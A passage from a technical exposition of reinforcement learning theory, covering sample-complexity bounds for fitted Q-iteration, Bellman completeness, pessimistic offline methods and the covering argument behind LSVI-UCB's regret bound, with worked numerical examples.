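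$$X_{f,f'} = \Big(f(s,a) - r - \gamma \max_{a'} f'(s',a')\Big)^2 - \Big((\mathcal{T}f')(s,a) - r - \gamma \max_{a'} f'(s',a')\Big)^2,$$

and apply Bernstein's inequality to each. There are $|\mathcal{F}|^2$ pairs, and $\log|\mathcal{F}|^2 = 2\log|\mathcal{F}|$, so reusing the data at most doubles the logarithm of the class size. Writing $\|g\|_\mu^2$ for the mean of $g^2$ under $\mu$, they obtain, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

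$$\|f_k - \mathcal{T}f_{k-1}\|_\mu^2 \le \frac{56\,V_{\max}^2 \log(|\mathcal{F}|^2/\delta)}{3n} \quad \text{for every } k.$$

The number of rounds does not appear, because a bound for every pair already covers every round.

When $\mathcal{F}$ is infinite, the argument needs a cover of the pairs $(f, f')$. If two functions differ by at most $\varepsilon$, their maxima over actions also differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Rounding both $f$ and $f'$ to members of an $\varepsilon$-cover therefore changes the residual $f - r - \gamma\max f'$ by at most $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$ at each data point. There are $N(\varepsilon)^2$ rounded pairs, so $2\log N(\varepsilon)$ replaces $2\log|\mathcal{F}|$. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) uses the same step in a finite-horizon algorithm, where replacing the learned value function with a nearby member of the cover changes the noise in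 each target by at most $2\varepsilon$.

### From regression error to the loss of the policy

The bound above concerns one round and the data distribution $\mu$. Turning it into a bound on the final policy takes three steps.

Concentrability bounds the effect of changing distributions. If a policy produces the distribution $\nu$ over state-action pairs at some step, then $\nu$ is at most $C\mu$ everywhere, so $\|g\|_\nu \le \sqrt{C}\,\|g\|_\mu$ for any function $g$.

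The error then accumulates over rounds. The difference $f_k - Q^*$ is the sum of the new regression error $f_k - \mathcal{T}f_{k-1}$ and the inherited error $\mathcal{T}f_{k-1} - \mathcal{T}Q^*$. The inherited part is at most $\gamma$ times the distance between $f_{k-1}$ and $Q^*$ one step later, under another distribution that some policy can produce. Repeating the argument back to $f_0$ gives

$$\|f_k - Q^*\|_\nu \le \frac{\sqrt{C}}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{j \le k}\|f_j - \mathcal{T}f_{j-1}\|_\mu + \gamma^k V_{\max}.$$

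Finally, at each step the greedy policy loses at most the error of $f_k$ at the optimal action plus its error at the chosen action. Adding up these losses with discounting multiplies the error by $2/(1-\gamma)$. As $k$ grows, the total loss is at most

$$\frac{2\sqrt{C}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{56\,V_{\max}^2\log(|\mathcal{F}|^2/\delta)}{3n}}.$$

Setting this equal to $\varepsilon V_{\max}$ and solving for $n$ gives about $75\,C\log(|\mathcal{F}|^2/\delta)/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4)$, which is Chen and Jiang's theorem:

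$$n = O\!\left(\frac{C\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}\right).$$

The factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ depends on the fast rate, since a squared error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ would give $1/\varepsilon^4$. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from errors accumulating over rounds and another from the steps of the policy. Solving for $n$ squares both, so the exponent of $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 4 when $\varepsilon$ is a fraction of $V_{\max}$, and 6 when the loss is in units of reward.

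Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.9$, $C = 10$, $\delta = 0.05$ and the class has $e^{100}$ functions, about $10^{43}$. Values go up to 10, so $\varepsilon = 0.1$ allows a loss of 1. The logarithm is $200 + 3 = 203$, and the bound requires about 150 billion tuples. Squaring the size of the class roughly doubles that number, while raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 multiplies it by 10,000. It takes 73 rounds to bring the effect of the starting function on the loss below 0.1, and using a fresh batch in each round would require almost 40 times as many tuples in total as reusing one dataset.

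### The double-sampling problem

Since $Q^*$ is the function that satisfies $f = \mathcal{T}f$, it may seem simpler to skip the rounds and minimise the squared residual with the same $f$ on both sides. For deterministic rewards, the expected value of that loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\big(f(s,a) - r - \gamma \max_{a'} f(s',a')\big)^2\Big] = \|f - \mathcal{T}f\|_\mu^2 + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\mathrm{Var}\big(\max_{a'} f(s',a') \mid s,a\big)\Big].$$

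The first term is the squared Bellman error, the quantity to minimise. The second term penalises functions whose values differ among the possible next states, and collecting more data does not remove it.

In a two-step process without discounting, the first state leads to A or B with probability 1/2 each. A gives reward 1, B gives reward 0, and half of the data come from each step. The true values have no Bellman error, but their loss is 1/8, because the value of the next state has variance 1/4 and this variance enters the loss on half of the tuples. Changing the values of A and B to 0.75 and 0.25 lowers the loss to its minimum, 1/16, but halves the difference between the two states.

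Given two independent next states from the same state and action, half the squared difference between their values is an unbiased estimate of the variance, which the learner can subtract from the loss. The need for two samples gives the double-sampling problem its name. Duan and colleagues show that simply minimising the corrected loss then gives a Bellman error close to the smallest in the class, even if $Q^*$ is far from every member. But collecting such pairs requires a simulator or a system that can return to an earlier state.

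Fitted Q-iteration avoids the problem by holding the target fixed within each round. In round $k$, the variance of $\max_{a'} f_{k-1}(s',a')$ is the same for every candidate $f$, so it does not affect which candidate fits best. Completeness ensures that $\mathcal{T}f_{k-1}$ is among the candidates.

The minimax variant estimates the variance with a second function class $\mathcal{G}$. Antos, Szepesvári and Munos (2007), in *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration*, introduced a correction of this kind. Write $L(g;f)$ for the mean squared difference on the data between $g(s,a)$ and the target $r + \gamma\max_{a'} f(s',a')$. The algorithm solves

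$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\,\max_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\,\big[L(f;f) - L(g;f)\big].$$

With unlimited data, the best $g$ is $\mathcal{T}f$, and its loss is the variance term, so subtracting that loss leaves the squared Bellman error. In the two-step example, the true values now score 0 and the shrunken values score 1/32. The correction works only if $\mathcal{G}$ contains $\mathcal{T}f$ for every $f \in \mathcal{F}$. Under that condition and realizability, Chen and Jiang prove the same sample complexity as before, with $\log(|\mathcal{F}||\mathcal{G}|/\delta)$ as the class term. They also show that when $\mathcal{G} = \mathcal{F}$ and the minimax value is positive, fitted Q-iteration has no fixed point and oscillates.

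Without double samples or completeness, class size can be almost useless for predicting how hard it is to minimise the Bellman error. Duan and colleagues construct problems with $S$ states, one action and two candidate functions, so the logarithm of the class size is always $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. In these problems, the excess squared Bellman error of any algorithm is at least of order $\min(1, \sqrt{S}/n)$.

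### How enlarging the class can break completeness

A richer class makes realizability easier to satisfy but can make fitted Q-iteration fail. Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, recall counterexamples from the 1990s in which the iteration diverges even though the class contains the optimal values and $\mathcal{T}f$ is computed exactly.

An example of this type needs only two states and one action. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and there are no rewards, so the optimal values are 0. A class containing only the zero function is complete. Adding every function with value $w$ at state 1 and $2w$ at state 2 breaks completeness, because the Bellman operator maps such a function to $2\gamma w$ at both states, which is outside the class unless $w = 0$. With equal data from the two states, the least-squares fit has the new weight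 $w' = 6\gamma w/5$. For $\gamma = 0.9$, every round multiplies the weight by 1.08, so the iteration diverges from any nonzero start, even without sampling error. Enlarging the class again, to all functions on the two states, restores completeness and convergence.

The same pattern appears when the class assigns one value per action to each group of states. Chen and Jiang prove that such a class is complete exactly when, for each action, all states in a group have the same reward and the same probability of moving to each group. Splitting a group adds functions but can break completeness, because states that share another group may differ in how likely they are to reach each half.

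Repairing completeness can also make the class much larger. Duan and colleagues point out that in the finite-horizon setting, adding a function at step $h$ requires adding an approximation of its Bellman image at step $h-1$, then an approximation of that function's image at step $h-2$, and so on back to the first step. The minimax variant stops this chain because the image only has to be in $\mathcal{G}$. For the same reason, a learner with a class $\mathcal{M}$ of candidate models of the environment needs only realizability. Chen and Jiang let $\mathcal{F}$ contain the optimal value function of each model, and $\mathcal{G}$ the result of applying each model's Bellman operator to each function in $\mathcal{F}$. Then $|\mathcal{G}| \le |\mathcal{M}|^2$, and the class term is at most about three times $\log|\mathcal{M}|$.

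If completeness holds only approximately, the loss has an extra term that does not shrink with $n$. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest squared distance, under $\mu$, from any $\mathcal{T}f$ to the nearest member of $\mathcal{F}$, called the inherent Bellman error. Chen and Jiang's extra term is $2\sqrt{C\epsilon}/(1-\gamma)^2$. In the example with 150 billion tuples this is $632\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so keeping it below 1 requires $\mathcal{F}$ to approximate every $\mathcal{T}f$ with a root-mean-square error of at most 0.0016, when values range up to 10. A larger class increases $\log|\mathcal{F}|$, but this adds little to the loss by comparison. Steier lists sharp guarantees for such misspecified classes among the open problems of offline learning.

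Most analyses still assume completeness or a small inherent Bellman error, according to *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration* (2025), which extends the algorithm to long-run average reward. *Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) instead reweights the tuples in the regression so that the fit is accurate where the current policy would go, rather than where the data happen to be. With weights of 0.05 and 0.95 in the two-state example, each round multiplies $w$ by about 0.91 instead of 1.08.

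In their general result, the learner replaces the maximum over actions with a smooth version controlled by a temperature, which starts high and gradually decreases. The class must contain the optimal function at the final temperature, and the learner must also estimate the weights from data that cover the relevant policies. The analysis uses a fresh batch for every regression, so it loses the benefit of reusing data.

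### Earlier bounds and local Rademacher complexity

Analyses before Chen and Jiang's covered infinite classes, but at a slower rate. Munos and Szepesvári study a learner that uses a simulator to draw several next states for every action at each sampled state. Their bounds depend on the class's covering numbers or its pseudo-dimension, which extends the VC dimension to real-valued functions. They compare drawing new samples in each round with reusing one set throughout, and find no serious loss from reuse. When $\gamma$ is close to 1 and many rounds are needed, reuse achieves smaller errors with fewer samples.

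Antos and colleagues require neither a simulator nor independent samples. Their data come from one trajectory of a fixed policy, so neighbouring tuples are dependent. They assume this dependence decays exponentially with the time between tuples. If it decayed only polynomially, their error bound would fall with the logarithm of the number of samples.

In each round, their algorithm evaluates a policy and then switches to the greedy policy for the estimated value function. This creates a difficulty that fitted Q-iteration does not have. Two functions that differ slightly can have different greedy actions, so a cover of $\mathcal{F}$ does not cover the greedy policies. They therefore use the VC dimension of the sets on which one member of the class exceeds another. For linear classes, this is the number of parameters. As the number of rounds grows, one term of their bound shrinks geometrically,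 while another, which comes from reusing the data, grows with the logarithm of that number.

In both papers, the policy's estimation error falls as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times in Chen and Jiang's theorem.

Duan and colleagues combine the faster rate with infinite classes. They work with horizon $H$ and $n$ tuples for each step, and define $\mathcal{E}(f)$ as the squared Bellman error averaged over the steps. The greedy policy of $f$ loses at most $2H\sqrt{C\,\mathcal{E}(f)}$. For fitted Q-iteration with a complete class, they prove that, up to a constant factor,

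$$\mathcal{E}(\hat f) \lesssim H\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h + \frac{H^2\log(H/\delta)}{n},$$

where $r_h$ is the radius at which the local Rademacher complexity of the step-$h$ class equals the radius itself. This radius takes the place of $\log|\mathcal{F}|/n$. It is at most $2d/n$ for a linear class with $d$ features. A cover at scale $1/n$ would give about $d\log n/n$, so with a million tuples per step localization saves a factor of about 14 before constants. For linear functions with only $s$ nonzero weights and Gaussian features, the radius is of order $s\log d/n$, times a factor for how correlated the features are.

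The regression at step $h$ uses a target fitted to the data of later steps, so the only complexity term in this bound is that of the regressors. The minimax algorithm chooses the functions for all steps jointly. Its bound also contains the complexities of $\mathcal{G}$ and of the class of maxima $\max_a f(s,a)$, and its fast rate requires a stronger coverage condition.

### Pessimism when the data cover only some policies

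All of these bounds assume that the data cover every policy, including bad ones. *A Tutorial* (2025) describes coverage of a single policy as closer to practice. With only that coverage, however, the regression may assign unrealistically high values to actions that rarely occur in the data, and the maximum in the next target selects those values. Pessimistic methods counter this by using low estimates where data are scarce.

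One approach subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of each state and action, the reverse of an exploration bonus. The penalty then becomes part of the next regression target, so the cover must account for the possible penalties as well as the value functions. The penalties can require a larger cover than the value functions do. For linear classes of dimension $d$, *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation* (2026) gives a log covering number of order $d$ for the value functions and $d^2$ for its uncertainty term.

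Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply pessimism only at the initial state $s_0$. For each policy $\pi$ in a class $\Pi$, their algorithm keeps the set $\mathcal{F}_\pi$ of functions that nearly satisfy the Bellman equation for $\pi$ on the data, with the same subtraction as in the minimax variant. It scores the policy by the lowest value in that set and returns the policy with the best score:

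$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\;\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_\pi} f(s_0,\pi).$$

The cutoff for $\mathcal{F}_\pi$ is $139\,V_{\max}^2\log(|\mathcal{F}||\Pi|/\delta)/n$, large enough that, with high probability, the true value function of every policy stays in its set. A policy that the data cover poorly has many consistent functions and so a low score. For a policy $\pi$ that the data cover well, the loss of $\hat\pi$ relative to $\pi$ is at most of order

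$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi\log(|\mathcal{F}||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $C_\pi$ is the largest ratio, over $f \in \mathcal{F}$, of the squared Bellman error on the pairs that $\pi$ visits to the squared Bellman error on the data. It never exceeds the corresponding ratio of probabilities, and it depends on no policy other than $\pi$. The required sample size grows as $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ rather than $1/(1-\gamma)^4$, a 100-fold reduction at $\gamma = 0.9$, ignoring constants. For linear problems with few actions, the method of Xie and colleagues requires fewer samples than the penalty method by a factor of order $d$.

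This result requires the class to contain the value function of every policy in $\Pi$ and to be complete for each policy's Bellman operator. The search over policies and functions is also computationally inefficient. Xie and colleagues give a practical version with a somewhat weaker guarantee.

Many practical methods estimate only $Q^*$. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, prove that realizability, completeness and coverage of the optimal policy are together not enough for such methods. In their construction, the first action leads through one of many intermediate states to either a good or a bad final state, both with optimal value 1. The action that appears in the data earns 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad state. Of the two actions missing from the data, one earns 1 in the bad state and the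 other earns $-2$. The class has four functions, and none of them distinguishes intermediate states that lead to the good state from those that lead to the bad one.

To choose the first action, the learner must either detect a small reward difference $\Delta$ or observe the same intermediate state in two kinds of tuple. Keeping the loss to at most $\varepsilon$ therefore requires at least on the order of $\min(\sqrt{S}, 1/\Delta^2)/\varepsilon$ samples. The data can narrow down $Q^*$ without determining which policy is safe.

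Liu and colleagues then identify conditions that remove this obstacle. One is a gap between the best and second-best action in every state, and another is regularization, which penalizes the policy for departing from a reference policy. With completeness and a Kullback–Leibler penalty of weight $\alpha$, they obtain the first sample complexity of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ for this setting. An earlier bound was of order $1/\varepsilon^4$, though it measured the loss without the penalty. The new bound depends on class size through $\log(|\mathcal{F}||\mathcal{G}|/\delta)$, as in the minimax variant, but its other factors are large. For $H = 10$ and $\alpha = 1$, it multiplies the estimation error by about 123,000. The same techniques give the first guarantee beyond the tabular case for Conservative Q-Learning, a widely used pessimistic algorithm.

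The sharpest rates so far are for regularized problems without transitions, for which Ji and colleagues compare the known bounds. With strong enough regularization, the loss falls as $1/n$, and for a general class of reward functions the best upper and lower bounds are both proportional to the log covering number. But they measure coverage differently, and the gap between them can be large. For a table with $S$ contexts and $A$ actions, the general upper bound can be about $SA$ times the optimal one that Ji and colleagues prove, or 400 times for 100 contexts and 4 actions.

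## Linear models with exploration: the covering step in LSVI-UCB

An exploring agent adds a bonus to the estimated values of actions it knows little about. This bonus enters the next regression target and enlarges the cover, as penalties do in pessimistic methods. In LSVI-UCB (least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds), the algorithm of Jin and colleagues, the bonuses account for almost the entire log covering number. This increases the regret bound by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of features.

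### Transitions that are linear in known features

The algorithm is for linear Markov decision processes. The learner knows a feature map $\phi$, which turns each state-action pair into a vector of $d$ numbers. The process is linear if, at every step $h$,

$$P_h(\cdot \mid s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \mu_h(\cdot)\rangle, \qquad r_h(s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \theta_h\rangle.$$

The learner does not know the $d$-dimensional vector $\theta_h$ or the $d$ signed measures over states that make up $\mu_h$. The feature vectors have Euclidean norm at most 1, and $\theta_h$ and the vector of total masses $\mu_h(\mathcal{S})$ each have norm at most $\sqrt{d}$.

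In the simplest case, $\phi(s,a)$ gives the known proportions in which the pair $(s,a)$ mixes $d$ unknown distributions over next states. Every tabular process is also linear, with $d = SA$ and one feature per pair that equals 1 for that pair and 0 for all others.

Linearity has a useful consequence for any bounded function $V$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s,a\big] = \Big\langle \phi(s,a), \int V\,d\mu_h \Big\rangle.$$

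The expected next value is linear in the features even if $V$ is not. Bellman completeness of the linear class would not guarantee this. Jamieson, in *Linear MDPs and Online RL*, points out that completeness only concerns the images of linear functions under the Bellman operator, whereas an optimistic agent's estimates include a bonus that puts them outside the class.

The assumption is strong, but a natural, seemingly weaker one implies it. Jin and colleagues prove that the transitions must be linear in $\phi$ if every policy's Bellman operator maps linear functions to linear functions, provided that there are finitely many states and each has two actions with different features.

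### One episode of LSVI-UCB

Before each episode $k$, the algorithm sets $Q_{H+1} = 0$ and works backward from step $H$ to step 1. With $\phi_\tau$ short for $\phi(s_h^\tau, a_h^\tau)$, it computes three things at each step:

$$\Lambda_h = \lambda I + \sum_{\tau=1}^{k-1} \phi_\tau\phi_\tau^\top,$$

$$w_h = \Lambda_h^{-1}\sum_{\tau=1}^{k-1}\phi_\tau\Big[r_h(s_h^\tau,a_h^\tau) + \max_a Q_{h+1}(s_{h+1}^\tau,a)\Big],$$

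$$Q_h(s,a) = \min\Big\{w_h^\top\phi(s,a) + \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\; H\Big\}.$$

The matrix $\Lambda_h$ measures how much data the agent has in each direction of feature space. The vector $w_h$ is the ridge regression solution, which minimises the squared prediction error plus $\lambda\|w\|^2$. Jin and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$, so $\Lambda_h$ is invertible even before the first episode. The last line adds the exploration bonus and truncates the result at $H$, the largest possible value. The agent then takes the action with the largest $Q_h(s,a)$ at each step of the episode.

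In the tabular case, the bonus is $\beta/\sqrt{\lambda + n}$ for a state-action pair that the agent has tried $n$ times. With general features, $1/(\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi)$ acts as the number of observations in the direction $\phi$. Suppose there are two features, $\lambda = 1$, and the agent has seen the vector $(1,0)$ 99 times and nothing else. The bonus is then $0.1\beta$ for $(1,0)$, $\beta$ for $(0,1)$ and about $0.80\beta$ for $(0.6, 0.8)$, because the larger component of that last vector is in the unexplored direction.

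LSVI-UCB has a running time of order $d^2AKT$, which does not depend on the number of states. According to Jin and colleagues, it was the first algorithm for linear processes with polynomial running time and sample complexity that needed neither a simulator nor further assumptions.

The analysis has to determine $\beta$. If $\beta$ is too small, the agent may underestimate a good action and never try it again. If $\beta$ is too large, the agent spends many episodes on actions it could already have ruled out.

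### The self-normalized inequality for a fixed value function

Suppose first that $V$ is a fixed function with values in $[0,H]$, chosen before the data arrive, and that the regression targets are $r_h + V(s')$. The noise in target $\tau$ is

$$\eta_\tau = V(s_{h+1}^\tau) - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s_h^\tau,a_h^\tau\big].$$

Let $w_V = \theta_h + \int V\,d\mu_h$ be the true weights and $\hat w_V$ the ridge estimate. Substituting the targets into the formula for the estimate gives

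$$\hat w_V - w_V = \Lambda_h^{-1}\Big(\sum_\tau \phi_\tau\eta_\tau - \lambda w_V\Big).$$

Write $\|x\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}$ for $\sqrt{x^\top\Lambda^{-1}x}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the prediction error at any pair with features $\phi$ satisfies

$$\big|\phi^\top(\hat w_V - w_V)\big| \le \|\phi\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}\Big(\Big\|\sum_\tau\phi_\tau\eta_\tau\Big\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}} + \sqrt{\lambda}\,\|w_V\|\Big).$$

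The first factor is the square root in the exploration bonus, so $\beta$ can be any upper bound on the bracket. The second term in the bracket is at most $2H\sqrt{d}$ when $\lambda = 1$.

For the first term, Jin and colleagues use an inequality that Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári proved in 2011. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $k$ at once,

$$\Big\|\sum_{\tau=1}^k\phi_\tau\eta_\tau\Big\|^2_{\Lambda_k^{-1}} \le 2H^2\left[\frac{d}{2}\log\frac{k+\lambda}{\lambda} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right],$$

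where $\Lambda_k$ contains the first $k$ feature vectors. The inequality is called self-normalized because the matrix that scales the sum consists of the same features as the sum. It allows each feature vector to depend on everything that happened before, as it does when an agent chooses its own actions. With a single feature that always equals 1, it becomes a bound of Hoeffding's type on the sum of the noise, and the additional term $\frac12\log(1+k/\lambda)$ pays for a guarantee that holds at every $k$. With $d$ features there are $d$ such terms. Taking the square root shows that a $\beta$ of order $H\sqrt{d}$ is enough for a fixed $V$, up to logarithmic factors.

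### The uniform version

In LSVI-UCB, the function in the target is $V_{h+1}(s) = \max_a Q_{h+1}(s,a)$, which depends on the data. Jin and colleagues therefore prove a bound for every $V$ in a class $\mathcal{V}$ that contains all the functions the algorithm could produce. If $|V| \le H$ throughout the class and $N(\varepsilon)$ is its covering number in the supremum norm, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $k$ and all $V \in \mathcal{V}$,

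$$\Big\|\sum_{\tau=1}^k\phi_\tau\big(V(s'_\tau) - \mathbb{E}[V(s'_\tau)\mid \text{past}]\big)\Big\|^2_{\Lambda_k^{-1}} \le 4H^2\left[\frac{d}{2}\log\frac{k+\lambda}{\lambda} + \log\frac{N(\varepsilon)}{\delta}\right] + \frac{8k^2\varepsilon^2}{\lambda}.$$

For the proof, let $\tilde V$ be a member of the cover within $\varepsilon$ of $V$, and write $V = \tilde V + \Delta$. The sum on the left splits into a part for $\tilde V$ and a part for $\Delta$. Since $\|x+y\|^2 \le 2\|x\|^2 + 2\|y\|^2$, we can bound the squared norm of each part separately and double the results.

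A union bound over the cover, as in the covering lemma, extends the inequality for a fixed function to $\tilde V$ by replacing $\log(1/\delta)$ with $\log(N(\varepsilon)/\delta)$. The doubling turns $2H^2$ into $4H^2$.

For the other part, $|\Delta| \le \varepsilon$, so $\Delta(s'_\tau)$ differs from its conditional mean by at most $2\varepsilon$. Each feature vector has length at most 1, so the sum of $k$ feature vectors weighted by these differences has length at most $2k\varepsilon$. Every eigenvalue of $\Lambda_k$ is at least $\lambda$, so the sum's squared $\Lambda_k^{-1}$-norm is at most $4k^2\varepsilon^2/\lambda$, and doubling this gives the last term.

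This rounding term grows with $k$, unlike the $2\varepsilon$ in the covering lemma for averages, because the inequality bounds a sum. Jin and colleagues choose $\varepsilon = dH/k$, which makes the term $8d^2H^2$ for $\lambda = 1$, the same order as the rest of the bound. Jamieson bounds the rounding error more tightly, by a multiple of $\varepsilon\sqrt{Kd}$ before squaring, which would allow a larger $\varepsilon$. This would improve the bound by at most a constant factor because the log covering number depends only logarithmically on $\varepsilon$.

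### Covering the optimistic value functions

The functions that LSVI-UCB produces all have the form

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\max_a\Big[w^\top\phi(s,a) + \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)}\Big],\; H\Big\}.$$

Let $L$ be an upper bound on the length of $w$ and $B$ one on $\beta$. For the algorithm, $L = 2H\sqrt{dk/\lambda}$ is large enough. Jin and colleagues prove that

$$\log N(\varepsilon) \le d\log\left(1+\frac{4L}{\varepsilon}\right) + d^2\log\left(1+\frac{8\sqrt{d}\,B^2}{\lambda\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

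They first combine $\beta$ and $\Lambda$ into one matrix, $M = \beta^2\Lambda^{-1}$, so that the bonus becomes $\sqrt{\phi^\top M\phi}$. Truncating two functions at $H$, or taking their maxima over actions, never increases the largest gap between them. Because $|\sqrt{x}-\sqrt{y}| \le \sqrt{|x-y|}$, two value functions with parameters $(w_1,M_1)$ and $(w_2,M_2)$ differ by at most

$$\|w_1-w_2\| + \sqrt{\|M_1-M_2\|_F},$$

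where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the length of the matrix when its entries are written out as one long vector. A cover of the weights with radius $\varepsilon/2$ and a cover of the matrices with radius $\varepsilon^2/4$ therefore give an $\varepsilon$-cover of $\mathcal{V}$.

The first term comes from covering the weights, which lie in a ball of radius $L$ in $d$ dimensions. The second comes from covering the matrices, which lie in a ball of radius $\sqrt{d}B^2/\lambda$ in $d^2$ dimensions. Because the matrices are symmetric, $d(d+1)/2$ dimensions would be enough, but this only reduces the coefficient by about half. The course slides *Exploration in Linear MDPs (Part II)* use separate covers for $\beta$ and $\Lambda^{-1}$ and obtain a matrix term with coefficient $2d^2$.

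Neither the number of states nor the number of actions appears in the bound. The $d^2$ comes entirely from the bonus. Without the bonus, $\log N(\varepsilon)$ would be of order $d$, and the uniform inequality would have the same order as the one for a fixed function.

With $\log N(\varepsilon)$ of order $d^2$, the right-hand side of the uniform inequality is of order $d^2H^2$, so $\beta$ must be of order $dH$. Jin and colleagues set $\beta = c\,dH\sqrt{\log(2dT/\delta)}$. This value must be at most $B$, the largest allowed $\beta$, and must also exceed a bound that depends on $B$. Because $B$ appears in that bound only inside a logarithm, a large enough constant $c$ satisfies both conditions.

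### Why a bound for the optimal value function is not enough

In the tabular case, the part of the proof that shows the estimates are optimistic, meaning $Q_h \ge Q_h^*$ everywhere, can avoid the uniform bound. It only needs to control the error for the fixed function $V^*_{h+1}$. If $V_{h+1} \ge V_{h+1}^*$, then the sample mean of $V_{h+1}$ is at least the sample mean of $V^*_{h+1}$, and a pointwise bound applies to the latter.

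This step can fail for regression estimates, because they may give some observations negative weight. Suppose the data contain only the feature vectors $(1,0)$ and $(\frac12,\frac12)$, many times each. The prediction at $(0,1)$ is then roughly twice the mean at $(\frac12,\frac12)$ minus the mean at $(1,0)$, so raising $V_{h+1}$ at next states that followed $(1,0)$ lowers the prediction.

The proof for LSVI-UCB compares the true expectations instead. If $V_{h+1} \ge V^*_{h+1}$, then the expected value of $V_{h+1}$ at the next state is at least that of $V^*_{h+1}$. The regression estimates the expectation of $V_{h+1}$ with an error no larger than the bonus, so adding the bonus gives at least $Q_h^*$. Truncation at $H$ preserves this lower bound because $Q_h^*$ never exceeds $H$. The induction runs backward from step $H+1$, where both value functions are zero. It depends on the cover because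 it uses the error bound for the learned function $V_{h+1}$.

### From the bonus to the regret

Optimism implies that the regret of an episode is at most the gap between the agent's estimate $V_1(s_1)$ and the true value of its policy. At each step, the estimate exceeds the reward plus the expected next estimate by at most twice the bonus, because the algorithm adds the bonus once and the regression error is at most the bonus. Up to mean-zero noise, the total regret is therefore at most twice the sum of the bonuses along the agent's trajectories.

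This sum cannot grow quickly, because each visit to a poorly explored direction makes $\Lambda_h$ larger. More precisely, a visit with features $\phi$ multiplies the determinant of $\Lambda_h$ by $1+\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi$. After $K$ episodes with $\lambda = 1$, the determinant is at most $(1+K/d)^d$, so at each step $h$

$$\sum_{k=1}^K \phi_k^\top\Lambda_{h,k}^{-1}\phi_k \le 2d\log(1+K/d),$$

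where $\Lambda_{h,k}$ is the matrix at the start of episode $k$. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the sum of the square roots is at most $\sqrt{2dK\log(1+K/d)}$. Multiplying by $2\beta$, adding up the $H$ steps and including the noise gives

$$\text{Regret}(K) \le 2\beta H\sqrt{2dK\log(1+K/d)} + 2H\sqrt{T\log(2dT/\delta)}.$$

With $\beta$ of order $dH$ and $T = KH$, the first term is of order $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$, which is the regret bound proved by Jin and colleagues. One factor of $d$ under the root comes from the determinant and the other two from $\beta^2$. If $V_{h+1}$ were a fixed function, $\beta$ would be of order $H\sqrt{d}$ and the regret bound of order $\sqrt{d^2H^3T}$. The cover therefore increases the regret bound by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$. It increases the sample complexity by a factor of $d$, to order $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ for a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal.

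Jamieson cites a lower bound of order $d\sqrt{H^3K}$, or $\sqrt{d^2H^2T}$, for linear processes. Its dependence on $d$ matches the regret for a fixed $V$, so the extra $\sqrt{d}$ is not inherent to the problem, and later algorithms remove it.

The result degrades gradually if the process is only approximately linear. Let $\zeta$ be the largest error of the linear model, measured in total variation distance for the transitions and in absolute value for the rewards. Jin and colleagues show that a larger bonus then keeps the additional regret to order $\zeta dHT$. The larger bonus has little effect on the covering argument because the log covering number grows only logarithmically with the size of the bonus. But regret cannot exceed $T$, so even if we ignore constants, the guarantee is vacuous unless $\zeta$ is below $1/(dH)$, which is 0.001 for $d = 100$ and $H = 10$.

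### The cost at 100 features

For $d = 100$, a factor of $\sqrt{d}$ means ten times the regret and 100 times as many episodes to reach the same average regret. The constants and logarithms make the gap larger. With $H = 10$, a million episodes, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = dH/K = 0.001$, the weights contribute about 2,050 to the log covering number and the bonus matrix contributes about 371,000.

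The table compares the resulting bounds with those for a hypothetical algorithm whose regression targets use a fixed $V$. The last row gives the number of episodes after which the regret bound falls below the trivial limit $KH$.

| | Fixed $V$ | Uniform over $\mathcal{V}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Order of $\beta$ | $H\sqrt{d}$ | $Hd$ |
| Order of regret | $\sqrt{d^2H^3T}$ | $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$ |
| $\beta$ after a million episodes | about 570 | about 12,750 |
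| Episodes until the bound is not vacuous | 6.6 billion | 5.8 trillion |

With $\beta = 12{,}750$, the bonus remains useless throughout the million episodes. Even a feature vector of length 1 that occurred in every episode would end with a bonus of 12.7, more than the largest possible value of 10. With $\beta = 570$, its bonus would be 0.57.

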